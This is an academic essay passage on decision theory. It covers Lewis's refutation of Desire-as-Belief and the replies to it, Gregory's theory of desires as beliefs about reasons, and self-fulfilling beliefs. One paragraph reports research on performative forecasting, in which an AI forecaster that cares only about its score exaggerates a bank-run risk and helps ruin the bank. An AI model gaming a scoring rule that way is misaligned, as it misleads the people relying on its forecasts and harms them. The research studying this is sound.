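Both members prefer E, but the coalition prefers F. Most of the weight on E comes from the second member, who finds neither event very desirable. Two markets would have the same problem if their prices were averages of the members' P and Q. The problem doesn't arise if each member considers the two events equally probable, which may be reasonable to assume about options the coalition hasn't yet chosen between. For preferences in general, Broome proves under strong assumptions that no coherent ranking can preserve all the preferences the members share unless they also agree about probabilities.

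## Desires as beliefs about what is good

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's beliefs about what is good have no special connection with what she wants. She can be sure that it would be good to exercise and still give exercise a low desirability. Anyone who thinks that wanting something is a matter of believing it to be good can rule this out with an equation:

V(A) = P(A is good)

This is the Desire-as-Belief thesis. It requires a scale of desirability from 0, for what is certainly not good, to 1, for what is certainly good.

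Lewis formulated the thesis for an imaginary opponent of Hume, intending to refute it. In the opponent's example, your department must choose between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. The opponent concludes that a belief moved you against your desires. A Humean can answer that wanting to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though a cold one. If the thesis is true, both descriptions fit, because your cold desire is exactly as strong as your belief.

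### Wanting a beetle to survive

In orthodox theory, the warning notice could weaken the thirsty woman's wish to drink from the tap, but no evidence could change what she wanted for its own sake. The thesis would let evidence change those desires too. Suppose she is 20% confident that the survival of a rare beetle is good in itself, so she wants it to survive with a strength of 0.2. A friend whose moral judgment she trusts tells her that it is good. The friend would have said so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Conditioning raises her credence to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43, and her desire rises with it, so she doesn't need a separate rule for revising desires.

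Philosophers with very different views about value could welcome this thesis. Bradley and Stefánsson treat it as a requirement on rational people, which many Humeans could accept because it doesn't make desires and beliefs the same state. They add that "good" could mean "would satisfy my considered desires" rather than "objectively good", which suits people who don't believe in objective values. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) describes Graham Oddie's ideal of a person who wants each thing just as much as she believes it to be good. If Lewis is right, nobody can live up to this ideal and also revise her beliefs rationally.

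Hájek and Pettit note that rotating P and V gives other pairs of functions that represent the same preferences, and that the equation can hold for one pair and fail for another. So the thesis is a claim about an agent's actual credences, which her preferences alone may not reveal.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis's first proof, from 1988, considered what happens when an agent's credences shift. P(A is good) changes by a linear formula, but V(A) changes by a ratio of two linear formulas, so the two do not stay equal. Lewis later called this proof "needlessly complicated" and published a simpler one in 1996.

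1. V(A) = P(A is good). This is the thesis, which must hold whatever the agent's credences are.
2. V_new(A) = P(A is good given A), where V_new is her desirability function after she learns A. The thesis must still hold at that point, and her new credences are her old ones given A.
3. V_new(A) = V(A). Philosophers call this premise Invariance. The desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by how probable each is given A, and learning A doesn't change those weights.
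4. Therefore P(A is good) = P(A is good given A). In other words, the news that Neiss has the job must not affect her credence that this is good.

The fourth line can be true for a while. Suppose the agent considers all four combinations equally likely:

| | A is good | A is not good |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss gets the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Neiss doesn't get the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her credence that A is good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given A. Then a well-informed colleague remarks that if the department hasn't hired Neiss, it has missed a good thing. The agent learns that either A is true or A is good, and nothing else. This rules out the bottom right cell, and the other three rise to 1/3:

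| | A is good | A is not good |
|---|---|---|
| Neiss gets the job | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neiss doesn't get the job | 1/3 | 0 |

Her credence that A is good is now 2/3, but her credence that A is good given A is still 1/2. The desirability of Neiss getting the job is therefore 2/3 by the first line but 1/2 by the second and third. So an agent who revises her credences by conditioning can't keep satisfying both the thesis and Invariance.

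Other evidence can also open a gap. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) let the agent learn that A and "A is good" are not both true. Starting from the first table, her credence that A is good falls to 1/3, but given A it falls to 0. Hájek and Pettit point out that weaker versions of the thesis fail too. If V(A) were only proportional to P(A is good), the constant would cancel out and the fourth line would still follow. Requiring only near-equality doesn't help either, because the gap can be very large. If the agent had begun with a credence of 0.001 that Neiss would get the job and an independent credence of 0.1 that this would be good, the colleague's remark would have raised her credence that this would be good to 0.99, but left it at 0.1 given A.

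The proof fails if the agent has already ruled out one of the four combinations, but Williams thinks a thesis that held only in such cases would hardly be worth defending. The title of a related paper by Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), states a similar conclusion.

Lewis's proof doesn't depend on what "good" means. Christian Piller therefore argues in *Doing What Is Best* that it proves too much, because it would refute every plausible theory of rationality. All such theories require us to want what we believe to be best by some standard, even if that standard is our own expected utility. However, we can meet this requirement without satisfying Lewis's equation, by wanting each option according to how good we expect its results to be.

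### Wanting what one already has

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, which Stefánsson also criticizes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be very excited to learn that she will. Nobody would pay to make something true if she already knew it was true. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates likewise holds that people desire only what they don't have. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Jeffrey's theory has the same consequence, because it keeps the desirability of a tautology fixed.

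Suppose Neiss getting the job has a desirability of 0.8, Meane getting it has 0.4, and both are equally likely. The tautology "Neiss or Meane gets the job" then has a desirability of 0.6. When the agent learns that Neiss has the job, only one possibility remains, so the tautology and "Neiss gets the job" must have the same desirability. If the value of each possibility stays fixed, as Lewis assumed, both are now 0.8. If the tautology's desirability stays fixed instead, both are now 0.6, and Invariance is false.

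Schwarz regards this as a choice between a fixed scale and one that moves, and finds that ordinary judgments support both. Suppose two independent things are worth $5 each to you. If you already have one, you should pay only $5 for the other, which fits the moving scale. But if we measure desirability by how happy you would be to learn that you have both, then having both is worth $10, which fits the fixed scale. Schwarz recommends keeping to the fixed scale, on which Invariance is true.

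The choice of scale matters more here than usual because the thesis equates desirabilities with credences, and nobody can choose a new zero for credences. If the desirability of A falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when the agent learns that Neiss has the job, her credence that this is good must also fall to 0.6, merely because it has happened. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this shouldn't worry believers in objective value, because only the numbers change and the ranking of possible worlds stays the same. That is a good answer for desirabilities, but the credence can fall without any change of mind only if "good" has changed its meaning, and they eventually accept that it does.

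Lewis argued that opponents of Hume must accept Invariance, because a fully specific possibility settles what is good as well as every other fact, so its value can't depend on our opinions about goodness. For example, in one possibility pain is the only good thing and we are all about to suffer forever. Lewis thinks we have to call this possibility good, and that our low opinion of pain only makes it extremely improbable. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness. We can accept that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having any view on whether it would be good if that were good.

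They prefer a framework from Bradley and List, in which each possible world combines a factual state with an evaluative state and only factual propositions can be good or bad. Bradley and List show that the thesis and Invariance can both be true in this framework, at least for propositions that describe the facts completely. This requires the probability of each world to equal the probability of its factual state times the probability of its evaluative state, so that learning a fact never changes a credence about values. The colleague's remark would still cause trouble because it mixes facts and values, but Bradley and List say we shouldn't expect Invariance to hold when the two are correlated.

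If facts are never evidence about values, as the first half of this defense claims, the thesis loses its main attraction. The woman's friend tells her a fact about the beetle, so hearing it couldn't raise her credence that the beetle's survival is good. A defender who wants to allow that people learn about value from testimony and experience therefore has to give up Invariance.

Williams raises a different doubt about the proof, questioning whether anyone could learn "A or A is good" and nothing else. Perhaps evidence about the facts always affects our views about value in some further way. A person could plausibly make the colleague's remark over lunch, but hearing it would also tell the agent something about the colleague.

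### Letting "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but find a loophole in it. Lewis requires a single proposition, "A is good", whose probability matches the desirability of A whatever the agent's credences are. They allow the matching proposition to vary with the agent's state of mind. After the colleague's remark, the proposition that "A is good" originally expressed has a probability of 2/3, but the sentence may now express a different proposition with a probability of 1/2.

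Lewis had anticipated this move and called it "too easy". Some proposition will nearly always have the right probability. The proposition that a fair coin will land heads has probability 1/2, for example, and nothing in the equation makes the new proposition about the goodness of hiring Neiss rather than about the coin.

Hájek and Pettit reply that some theories of value give the shifting proposition a definite content. On a view that G. E. Moore discussed, "A is good" means "I approve of A", so what makes it true depends on the speaker. The usual objection is that two people arguing about whether something is good would then not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people assume their minds work alike, so a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has made a mistake. But on this view, the woman's credence that the beetle's survival is good is about her own attitudes.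 Her friend's remark is evidence that its survival is good only if the friend knows her attitudes or can guess what she will come to approve of.

Their other example is more natural. On many theories, the right option is the one with the best expected results, given the agent's own credences and values. Drinking from the tap is then right for the woman before she reads the notice and wrong afterwards, so which option counts as "right" depends on her credences. This can explain why she wants to do what she thinks is right, but it is less successful at matching the strength of her desire to her degree of belief. If she knows her own credences and values, she can work out almost for certain which option is right, whether she wants it desperately or only slightly more than the next best one.

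### Two people overboard

Lewis's equation has another flaw, which remains even if we reject Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a sailing trip on which two of your friends fall into the water. You are about 95% sure that it would be good to save one of them, so under the equation the desirability of saving one is 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but the equation treats desirability as a probability, so it can't be higher than 1.

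Saving two friends is twice as desirable as saving one if you are indifferent between saving one for certain and a coin flip between saving both and saving neither. If saving neither has a desirability of 0 and saving both has at most 1, saving one has at most 0.5. You could then be no more confident that saving one friend is good than that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, the limit would be 1/6. A defender could keep a high credence that saving one is good by setting saving one at 0.90 and saving both at 0.95, but then you would hardly care about the second friend once the first was safe.

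The thesis confuses how sure you are that something is good with how good it is. Piller explains the difference with a phone. You can be certain that your phone works half the time, or you can be half certain that it always works. Hájek and Pettit's version has the same flaw, since it also treats goodness as all or nothing. The obvious repair is to allow degrees of goodness and average over them:

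V(A) = Σ i × P(A is good to degree i)

If someone is certain that saving one friend is good to degree 0.5 and that saving both is good to degree 1, the desirabilities are correct. But Lewis had already extended his proof to cover degrees of goodness, so this version escapes the proof only if Invariance is false.

### Expecting good

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a version that survives even if Invariance is true. A rational person wants something exactly as much as the good she expects if it is true:

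V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i given A)

Suppose that if you save one friend, there is a 20% chance that someone else saves the other. The desirability of saving one is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The equation uses only probabilities given A and contains no proposition of the form "A is good". Learning A leaves these probabilities unchanged, so Lewis's proof doesn't apply.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that this equation follows from Jeffrey's formula if each world's goodness is its desirability for the agent. Because they reject Invariance, they also have to let the levels of goodness shift. When the agent learns that Neiss has the job, the worlds in which Neiss gets it move closer to the neutral level, so the set of worlds that are good to any given degree changes. Schwarz doesn't need this adjustment because his scale is fixed.

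Broome argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept the equation, and that they disagree only about what makes a world good. This makes the equation safe from their dispute, but a weak form of the idea that desires are beliefs, because if a world is good to the degree that the agent wants it, the equation is just Jeffrey's formula. Williams adds that the equation uses only judgments about complete outcomes. This leaves unexplained how someone can act on the belief that it is good to give this money to charity.

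If goodness is objective, the equation derives desires from beliefs. Lewis considered a simple version, Desire by Necessity, in which V(A) is the probability that something objectively good happens given A. He did not try to refute it, according to *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell, 2017). On this version, two rational people with the same beliefs would have to want the same things, which Lewis thought made it too implausible to be worth arguing against.

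Ittay Nissan-Rozen tried to refute Broome's equation in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015), which proves that the equation and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. The equation by itself is consistent with decision theory, but anyone who accepts it has to reject at least one of the other conditions.

### Campbell's rescue

Campbell accepts Invariance and objects to the table instead, where A and "A is good" appear as independent propositions. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good if H is true and trivially not good if H is false, so by the thesis V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. The desirability of a tautology is the average of these, which is P(H). After the agent learns A, the tautology and A have the same desirability, so V(A) must be the probability of H given A. Combining this with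 the thesis gives

P(A is good) = P(H given A)

On this account, the agent's credence that A is good is a conditional credence, P(H given A). Suppose she initially considers the four combinations of A and H equally likely. If she then learns "A or H", P(H given A) stays at 1/2. V(A) and her credence that A is good therefore also stay at 1/2, and there is no contradiction.

But the contradiction returns if "A is good" is an ordinary proposition. If the agent learned H, the probability of H given A would be 1, so by Campbell's equation she would be certain that A was good. If she learned that H was false, she would be certain that A was not good. Her present credence that A is good must be the weighted average of these two results, 1 × P(H) + 0 × P(not H), which is P(H). So P(H) would always have to equal P(H given A), but after she learns "A or H", P(H) is 2/3 and P(H given A) is 1/2.

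This is a version of a result about conditionals that Lewis proved in 1976: no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability. Campbell expects this reply and answers that it would be a different argument from Lewis's, and that philosophers still dispute the older result. The argument is different, but it looks like a good one, and Campbell's own derivation supplies the premise it needs. Bradley and Stefánsson accept a similar equation for degrees of goodness, but they avoid the contradiction only by letting the meanings shift.

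Campbell also lets H vary from person to person, so people with the same beliefs can want different things. H then resembles the success variable in control as inference. A Humean could say that two people who judge everything by different versions of H have different desires, and that their beliefs don't explain the difference.

### Causes, and agents without exact credences

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that the opponent of Hume could escape by switching to a causal theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. Invariance then fails, as a puzzle devised by William Newcomb shows. A person can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and she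 is 50% sure she will take both. Taking both can't change what is in the closed box, so the causal value of taking both is 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $501,000. If she learns that she will take both, she can be sure the million isn't there, and the value drops to $1,000.

Williams shows that this escape fails. For agents who know the relevant objective chances, or exactly how their acts affect the world, causal and evidential values can coincide, and one can rebuild Lewis's proof with chances in place of credences. Williams finds that the rebuilt proof doesn't work in one formulation of causal decision theory, favored by Joyce, but rejects that formulation for other reasons. The example of the friends in the water is also a problem for any causal version with only two levels of goodness.

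Byrne and Hájek mention two other replies to Lewis. The first is that he refuted the thesis only for highly idealized agents. Ordinary people do rarely have credences exact enough to compare with their desires, but a thesis about how rational people should be would be much less interesting if the most rational people couldn't satisfy it. The second reply is that decision theory can't express what opponents of Hume believe. This is more promising, since the problems so far have come from trying to match degrees of desire with degrees of belief.

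### Frederic's obligations

Lewis's proof concerns an agent who learns something, so an agent could still satisfy the equation at a single moment. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief* (2025), Schwarz asks what such an agent would have to believe. Schwarz's agent, Frederic, wants only that whatever ought to be the case is the case, so V(A) equals his credence that A ought to be the case. For Frederic, a fully specific world has value 1 if it ought to be the case by its own norms, and 0 otherwise.

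Suppose Frederic sees three ways his evening could go, each treated as a complete world: he visits his mother (probability 1/4), visits his father (1/4), or stays at home (1/2). Each visit has a value of 1, and staying at home has a value of 0. The desirability of visiting his mother is 1, so he is certain that he ought to visit her. If he doesn't visit her, the probability that he visits his father is (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. The desirability of not visiting his mother is therefore 1/3, so he is 1/3 confident that he ought not to visit her. He must then have a credence of 1/3 that he is in a moral dilemma, where he both ought to visit her and ought not to.

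It would be strange if wanting to do what one ought committed someone to taking moral dilemmas seriously, though some philosophers do believe in them. Schwarz tries two repairs, but neither helps. The first gives a value of 1 to worlds that are merely permissible. The second gives a value of −1 to worlds that ought not to be the case and 0 to worlds that are neither required nor forbidden. Under the second, the equation would even require a credence of −1 in some obligations, unless Frederic had ruled out the forbidden worlds.

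The result is less damaging if the equation is about goodness, because opposites can both be good. It can be good to go out this evening and also good to stay in. But then Frederic can't decide what to do just by believing that an option is good. He would also need a belief about which option is better.

### Gregory's theory of reasons

Alex Gregory's *Desire as Belief* (2021) abandons the equation and identifies desires directly with beliefs. As Gregory (2022) summarizes the theory, to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about, meaning a consideration in favor of doing so. According to Michael Milona's review of the book in *Mind*, Gregory compares desire to disbelief. Disbelieving that it is raining is simply believing that it isn't, and a desire is likewise an ordinary belief with a particular kind of content. Such a belief has both directions of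 fit, since it is correct only if it is true, and it disposes the believer to change the world.

Gregory takes desires to be beliefs about reasons rather than about goodness, partly because of an example from David Velleman. In it, Satan wants evil things because they are evil, so he doesn't seem to believe that they are good. He could still believe he has reasons to pursue them. The beliefs must also be about one's own reasons. If you think a friend has good reason to call his mother, that belief doesn't incline you to call her.

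Lewis's proof doesn't apply directly to this theory, because the strength of a desire is how weighty the person takes the reason to be, not a credence. For example, you can be certain that you have a strong reason to save one friend and a stronger reason to save both. But if you were unsure how weighty a reason was, it would be natural to measure the desire's strength by the reason's expected weight, and the problems of the version with degrees might return.

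Gregory has two main arguments. The first combines the Humean premise that only desires can motivate us with the anti-Humean premise that beliefs about our own reasons can motivate us. It follows that those beliefs are desires. The second is about rationality. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, it makes more sense for Vernon to buy one, even if both would enjoy it equally. Believing that one has a reason to do something also makes it more rational to do it. If desires are such beliefs, the two facts have the same explanation.

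Ordinary speech seems to count against the theory, because someone can naturally say she has good reasons to donate to charity but doesn't want to. Gregory replies that "I don't want to" often means "I want not to", so the speaker is reporting a second belief, that she also has reasons to keep the money. Milona finds this reply less convincing in the case of Kunal, who is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at the soup kitchen, but goes because he has most reason to. Kunal admits to a weak desire but says something else moved him. Gregory could insist that this was also a desire, as the Humean did when you voted for Meane, but people who don't already believe that only desires motivate have little reason to agree.

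Weakness of will is a more familiar objection. A smoker who believes he has most reason to quit lights a cigarette anyway. If desires were beliefs about reasons, it might seem that he should want to quit more than he wants to smoke, and act accordingly. A partial answer is that he may believe the pleasure is some reason to smoke, and people don't always act on the reason they consider strongest. Gregory holds that beliefs about reasons only dispose us to act, and that a desire's strength can differ from how strongly it moves us.

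If the smoker denies that he has any reason to smoke, Gregory can reply that the smoker still believes he has one. People sometimes keep a belief after rejecting it on conscious reflection. Gregory's example is someone who sincerely says that women and men are intellectual equals but still acts as though he thought otherwise. The smoker's belief may be like this. This explanation is plausible for an old habit, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any persistent desire could be counted as a persistent belief.

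Milona's hardest case is a thirsty worker who, after hours in the sun, feels drawn to a vat of creamy red paint because it reminds her of a strawberry smoothie. She knows that it would taste awful and that she has no reason to drink it. Her attraction seems to be a desire, but if it were a belief, she would be wildly inconsistent. It is more like an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack 2023) defends a similar view, that desires are quasi-perceptual appearances of value, and argues that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence.

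Gregory could reply that the worker is only thirsty, and that thirst is a bodily feeling that usually comes with a desire but isn't one. Gregory also argues that appearances can't explain why desires make actions rational. If we know that something is an illusion, we should act on what we believe, not on what we see. This is a serious problem for the rival view's account of considered desires, like the woman's wish to stay healthy. It is less serious for the desire to drink paint, since that desire doesn't make drinking it any more rational.

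The theory still has defenders. Campbell (2018), in *Doxastic desire and attitudinal monism*, argues for a version on which belief can play every role that Humeans assign to desire. In his recent book *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, reviewed by Gregory (2026), Allan Hazlett also maintains that desires can be accurate or inaccurate.

Animals present a different difficulty, because a dog seems to want its dinner but probably has no concept of a reason. Gregory answers that a state is a belief about reasons because of its role in someone's thinking. Such a belief responds to beliefs about what is good and about means and ends, and it leads to further beliefs about reasons and to action. Human desires have this role, but the states that move animals only approximate it, so Gregory calls those states desire-like. Gregory also denies that human desires are the same primitive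 states with reasoning added.

This view is consistent, but it implies that when a hungry dog and its hungry owner both head for the kitchen, only the owner wants dinner in the strict sense. Anyone who holds it must also accept that some state other than a belief about reasons can make an animal go to its food. A Humean can then ask why people shouldn't have such states too, and whether the worker looking at the paint is in one of them.

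## Self-fulfilling beliefs and wishful thinking

The thirsty woman in the cottage can't clean the pipes by believing that they are clean. If her thirst leads her to believe it anyway, she is deceiving herself. But her belief that she will walk to the shop may be what makes her go. Beliefs like this, which help to make themselves true, offer the best chance of holding a goal as a belief without self-deception. The Gifford lecture *Self-Verifying Beliefs* finds the idea of a self-fulfilling belief in Virgil, who wrote that the crew in a boat race can because they think they can, and in William James, who thought that faith in a fact can help to create the fact.

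### Intending as believing

David Velleman built a theory of intention on self-fulfilling beliefs. As Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, Velleman takes an intention to be the belief that one will do something as a result of having that belief. If a woman believes in this way that she will walk to the shop, and the belief causes her to walk there, it was true and she has not fooled herself.

Kieran Setiya also identifies intentions with beliefs. Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul, however, hold that people can intend to do something without believing that they will. Philip Clark argues in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, but that the intention is not the belief.

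A belief can fulfill itself without being an intention. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake, but who doesn't intend to stay awake. Velleman therefore adds that a desire for the belief to come true must motivate the belief. This condition excludes the insomniac's belief, but the theory then treats only intentions as beliefs, and desires remain a separate kind of state.

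### Ratoff's reduction of desires

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, argues that desires, intentions and even reasons for action all reduce to beliefs and evidence. The main argument is that this view is simpler, since there is no need for two kinds of mental state and two sets of norms if one of each can explain everything people do. Ratoff adds that predictive processing seems to imply the same view, and quotes Friston's remark that "value is evidence".

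On this account, a habit of expecting the future to resemble the past moves you to act. Deciding what to do begins with thinking about outcomes you could bring about. You have a lifetime of evidence that you and other people pursue certain things for their own sake, such as your own well-being and the good of others. You infer that you will pursue them again, and this prediction is your intention to do so. You then infer the most likely cause of the predicted outcome. If you predict that you will eat a burrito for lunch, the most likely cause is that you will walk to the food truck and buy one. The inference continues unconsciously until it reaches predictions about your muscles, which make the muscles contract.

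Most predictions about oneself are not intentions, so Ratoff has to say which ones are. A guest at a party decides to tell a risqué joke, knowing that it will offend the prudish host. She believes that she will tell the joke and that she will offend him, but she intends only the first. Bratman's pessimistic actor believes that this very belief will make him stumble over his lines, but he does not intend to stumble. Ratoff answers that an intention is the belief that one will do something intentionally because this belief puts rational pressure on one to plan it. The guest thinks that she will tell the joke only if she works out how, so she must either start planning or give up the belief that she will tell it. Her belief that she will offend the host and the actor's belief that he will stumble are not intentions because neither outcome needs a plan.

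In a harder case, a reliable seer tells you that you will kill your father because you will now come to believe, in just this complicated way, that you will. If you trust the seer, you seem to get an intention to murder from the seer's testimony. Ratoff replies that you couldn't rationally believe the prophecy in that form, because you have never pursued anything like your father's death for its own sake and didn't infer it as a means to something you do pursue. At most, you could foresee that you will kill him some day for some other reason.

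This reply works for most people, but only because they have behaved well in the past. Someone who has often been cruel for the sake of it has plenty of evidence that he will be cruel again, and on Ratoff's theory that evidence is a reason for him to be cruel. Ratoff also counts other people's behavior as evidence, which would suggest that he won't be cruel, but a person's own past is usually a better guide to what he will do.

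### Running ahead of the evidence

Suppose a woman who has never been a runner is deciding whether to go for a run tomorrow. She has little evidence that she will. If she waits for evidence, she may never start, but if she forms the belief first, her evidence does not yet support it. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes use James's example of a leap between rocks in presenting Rae Langton's worry about whether anyone can form a self-fulfilling belief simply out of confidence that it will fulfill itself. According to Antill, some philosophers consider such beliefs an important counterexample to the common view that we cannot, and ought not to, believe things at will.

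If the woman knows that she will probably run once she believes she will, her evidence supports the belief from the moment she has it. This answers part of the worry, because she isn't believing against her evidence, like someone who believes the tap water is clean while looking at a warning notice. But before she forms the belief, her evidence supports only the conditional claim that she will probably run if she believes she will, which doesn't settle whether she should form it.

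Velleman can say that a desire settles whether the agent will run, but Ratoff has to find the answer in the evidence. Her history of looking after her health might suggest that she will run, but she has an equally long history of looking after her comfort. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the norms of belief require her to suspend judgment, and her planning stops. Ratoff discusses this problem briefly and suggests that the evidence is never perfectly balanced. Even so, a slight imbalance would justify only a credence slightly above one half. People often choose between two nearly equal options and then fully expect to do what they chose, and this confidence can't come from a slight imbalance in the evidence.

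### Several accurate predictions

We can put numbers on her choice. Suppose she runs with probability 0.95 if she predicts that she will, and with probability 0.05 if she predicts that she won't. A credence of 0.95 is then exactly right if she holds it, and so is a credence of 0.05. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she runs and 0 if she doesn't. For the optimistic credence, the expected error is

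0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

The pessimistic credence has the same expected error, so wanting to be accurate gives her no reason to prefer either one. Holton notes that Velleman saw this as a clue to the nature of freedom, because we can sometimes affirm either of two incompatible predictions and be right whichever we choose.

If one prediction is more likely to fulfil itself than the other, accuracy breaks the tie, but for a bad reason. Suppose it often rains, so that predicting a run makes it only 80% likely. The expected error of that prediction is then 0.16, while the expected error of predicting a day on the sofa is still 0.0475. An agent who cared only about accuracy would stay at home because staying at home is easier to predict, which is another instance of the dark room problem.

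Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that influence what they forecast. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a bank run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

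| Forecast | Probability after the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 are all self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between others never has the best accuracy score among them, which rules out 0.60. The other two score equally well, although a bank run is unlikely under one and likely under the other. A forecast that isn't self-fulfilling scores best overall. Announcing that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely, so an expert who wanted only a good score would exaggerate the risk and help to ruin the bank.

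A forecaster that ignores its own influence could instead start with any forecast, work out the probability that this forecast would produce, adopt that as its new forecast, and repeat. If it starts below 0.60, it ends up at 0.10, and if it starts above 0.60, it ends up at 0.90. So a forecaster doesn't need a preference to select one self-fulfilling prediction over another, because its starting forecast can determine which one it reaches.

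A similar answer follows from Ngo's view that people's self-images fit earlier ones and ultimately derive from past reward. In the discussion of *On Goal-Models*, Ngo adds that a well-established identity can survive much negative reward, and that some people keep theirs under torture. On this account, a lifelong runner starts out near 0.95 and the novice near 0.05, and neither has to consult a preference.

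This explains why people stay the same better than why they change. If fitting earlier identities were all that mattered, people could settle into miserable identities as easily as happy ones, and the novice would never run. Reward has to explain why she might, perhaps because a short jog for the bus once felt good. She may now have only the prediction that she will run, but the earlier reward favored one outcome over another for a reason other than accuracy, as a preference does. The explanation therefore has to include something like a preference, though not necessarily as a separate state in her mind when she decides.

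Accuracy also makes trouble when it becomes a goal in its own right. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, imagines a student, Sony, who faces a course on mathematical proofs. He will do well if he completes some unpleasant preparation, but he can't make himself prepare if he is very pessimistic, and his history suggests a 50% chance that he will be. A credence of 0.5 in failure seems reasonable and has an expected error of 0.25. If he became certain that he would do badly, however, he wouldn't prepare, he would almost certainly do badly, and his expected error would be close to zero. The theory that rational credences are those with the best expected accuracy, if one adopts them, therefore tells him not to have the reasonable credence. (By the same reasoning, he could be certain that he will do well.)

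In a case that Marxen adapts from Hilary Greaves, Emily can see a child in front of her. Five more children will each come out to play with probability 0.5, but all five will certainly come if she has zero credence that the first child is there. If she believes what she sees, her average error over the six children is about 0.21. If she denies it, she can predict the other five perfectly, which reduces the average to 0.17.

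Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply by appealing to direction of fit. Beliefs should conform to the world, so we should judge a credence by the world as the agent now expects it to be, and ignore how holding the credence would change the world. Marxen objects that this is hard to combine with the idea that rational belief aims at acquiring accuracy, and concludes that this idea is the source of the problem. If Marxen is right, forming beliefs in order to achieve a goal can lead to beliefs that don't fit the evidence, even when the goal is accuracy.

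### Whether to keep forecasts and goals apart

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety and neuroscience researcher, thinks the way to avoid wishful thinking is to separate beliefs from plans and desires and update them by different rules. In his account of the brain, a model of the world learns from errors in predicting the senses, and nothing adjusts it to increase reward. Another part learns to estimate how much reward is coming. People sometimes think wishfully, but they don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find a thick wad of cash. Byrnes objects that active inference makes the problem worse by combining plans, desires and beliefs in one framework. This objection is strong against rigid optimistic predictions but weaker against versions that store preferences in a separate distribution, since these already update preferences and beliefs differently.

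A post from March 2026 makes a similar case. It recommends simulating the future without bias, choosing only what to do now, and leaving later choices until one knows more. The alternative is to bias the simulation, for instance by refusing to imagine futures that lack what one wants. The easiest way to ignore a bad future is to call it improbable, which leaves people unprepared when it happens. The mechanism is plausible, but the post supports it only with personal observation, not experiments.

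Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, agrees that planning and prediction are very different kinds of mental work. He grants that the human brain reuses some of its predictive machinery to send control signals, but considers this bad design. He compares equations that add planning and prediction together to a town sign that shows the sum of the town's elevation, population and founding year.

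According to one reply, this is true for an agent with a few hypotheses and a few possible acts, but not for someone writing a blog post, who has far too many possible posts to compare one by one. She has to plan in pieces. To decide whether to write for experts or beginners, she needs to predict whether the post will include a certain difficult idea. When she turns to the idea, she decides whether to include it and predicts which audience she will write for. Each piece of the plan is therefore a decision while she is working on it and a prediction while she is working on another piece.

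People often plan by predicting some of their own choices and fitting the others to them, but they still need preferences to choose between plans. Suppose a writer is deciding whether to write a post for experts or beginners, and whether to include a difficult idea. A post for experts with the idea is worth 10 to her, a post for beginners without it is worth 6, and the other two combinations are worth nothing. If she predicts that she will include the idea, she should write for experts, and if she predicts that she will write for experts, she should include the idea. Writing for beginners and leaving the idea out support each other in the same way. Either pair of predictions would come true if she acted on it, so her only reason to choose the first is that she values the result more.

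Anna Salamon defends a milder way of mixing preferences and beliefs in *Believing In* (2024). Salamon once asked volunteers at the Center for Applied Rationality to write down something they believed, and got answers such as "kindness" and "the environment". Salamon now thinks these were not failed attempts at prediction. Ordinary beliefs are like bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect, while believing in something is more like backing a project on a crowdfunding site, where the backing helps it succeed. It makes sense to believe in good things rather than bad ones, and to describe how strongly one believes in them instead of giving a probability. Like predictions, these commitments still guide action, should be consistent with each other, and should change with experience.

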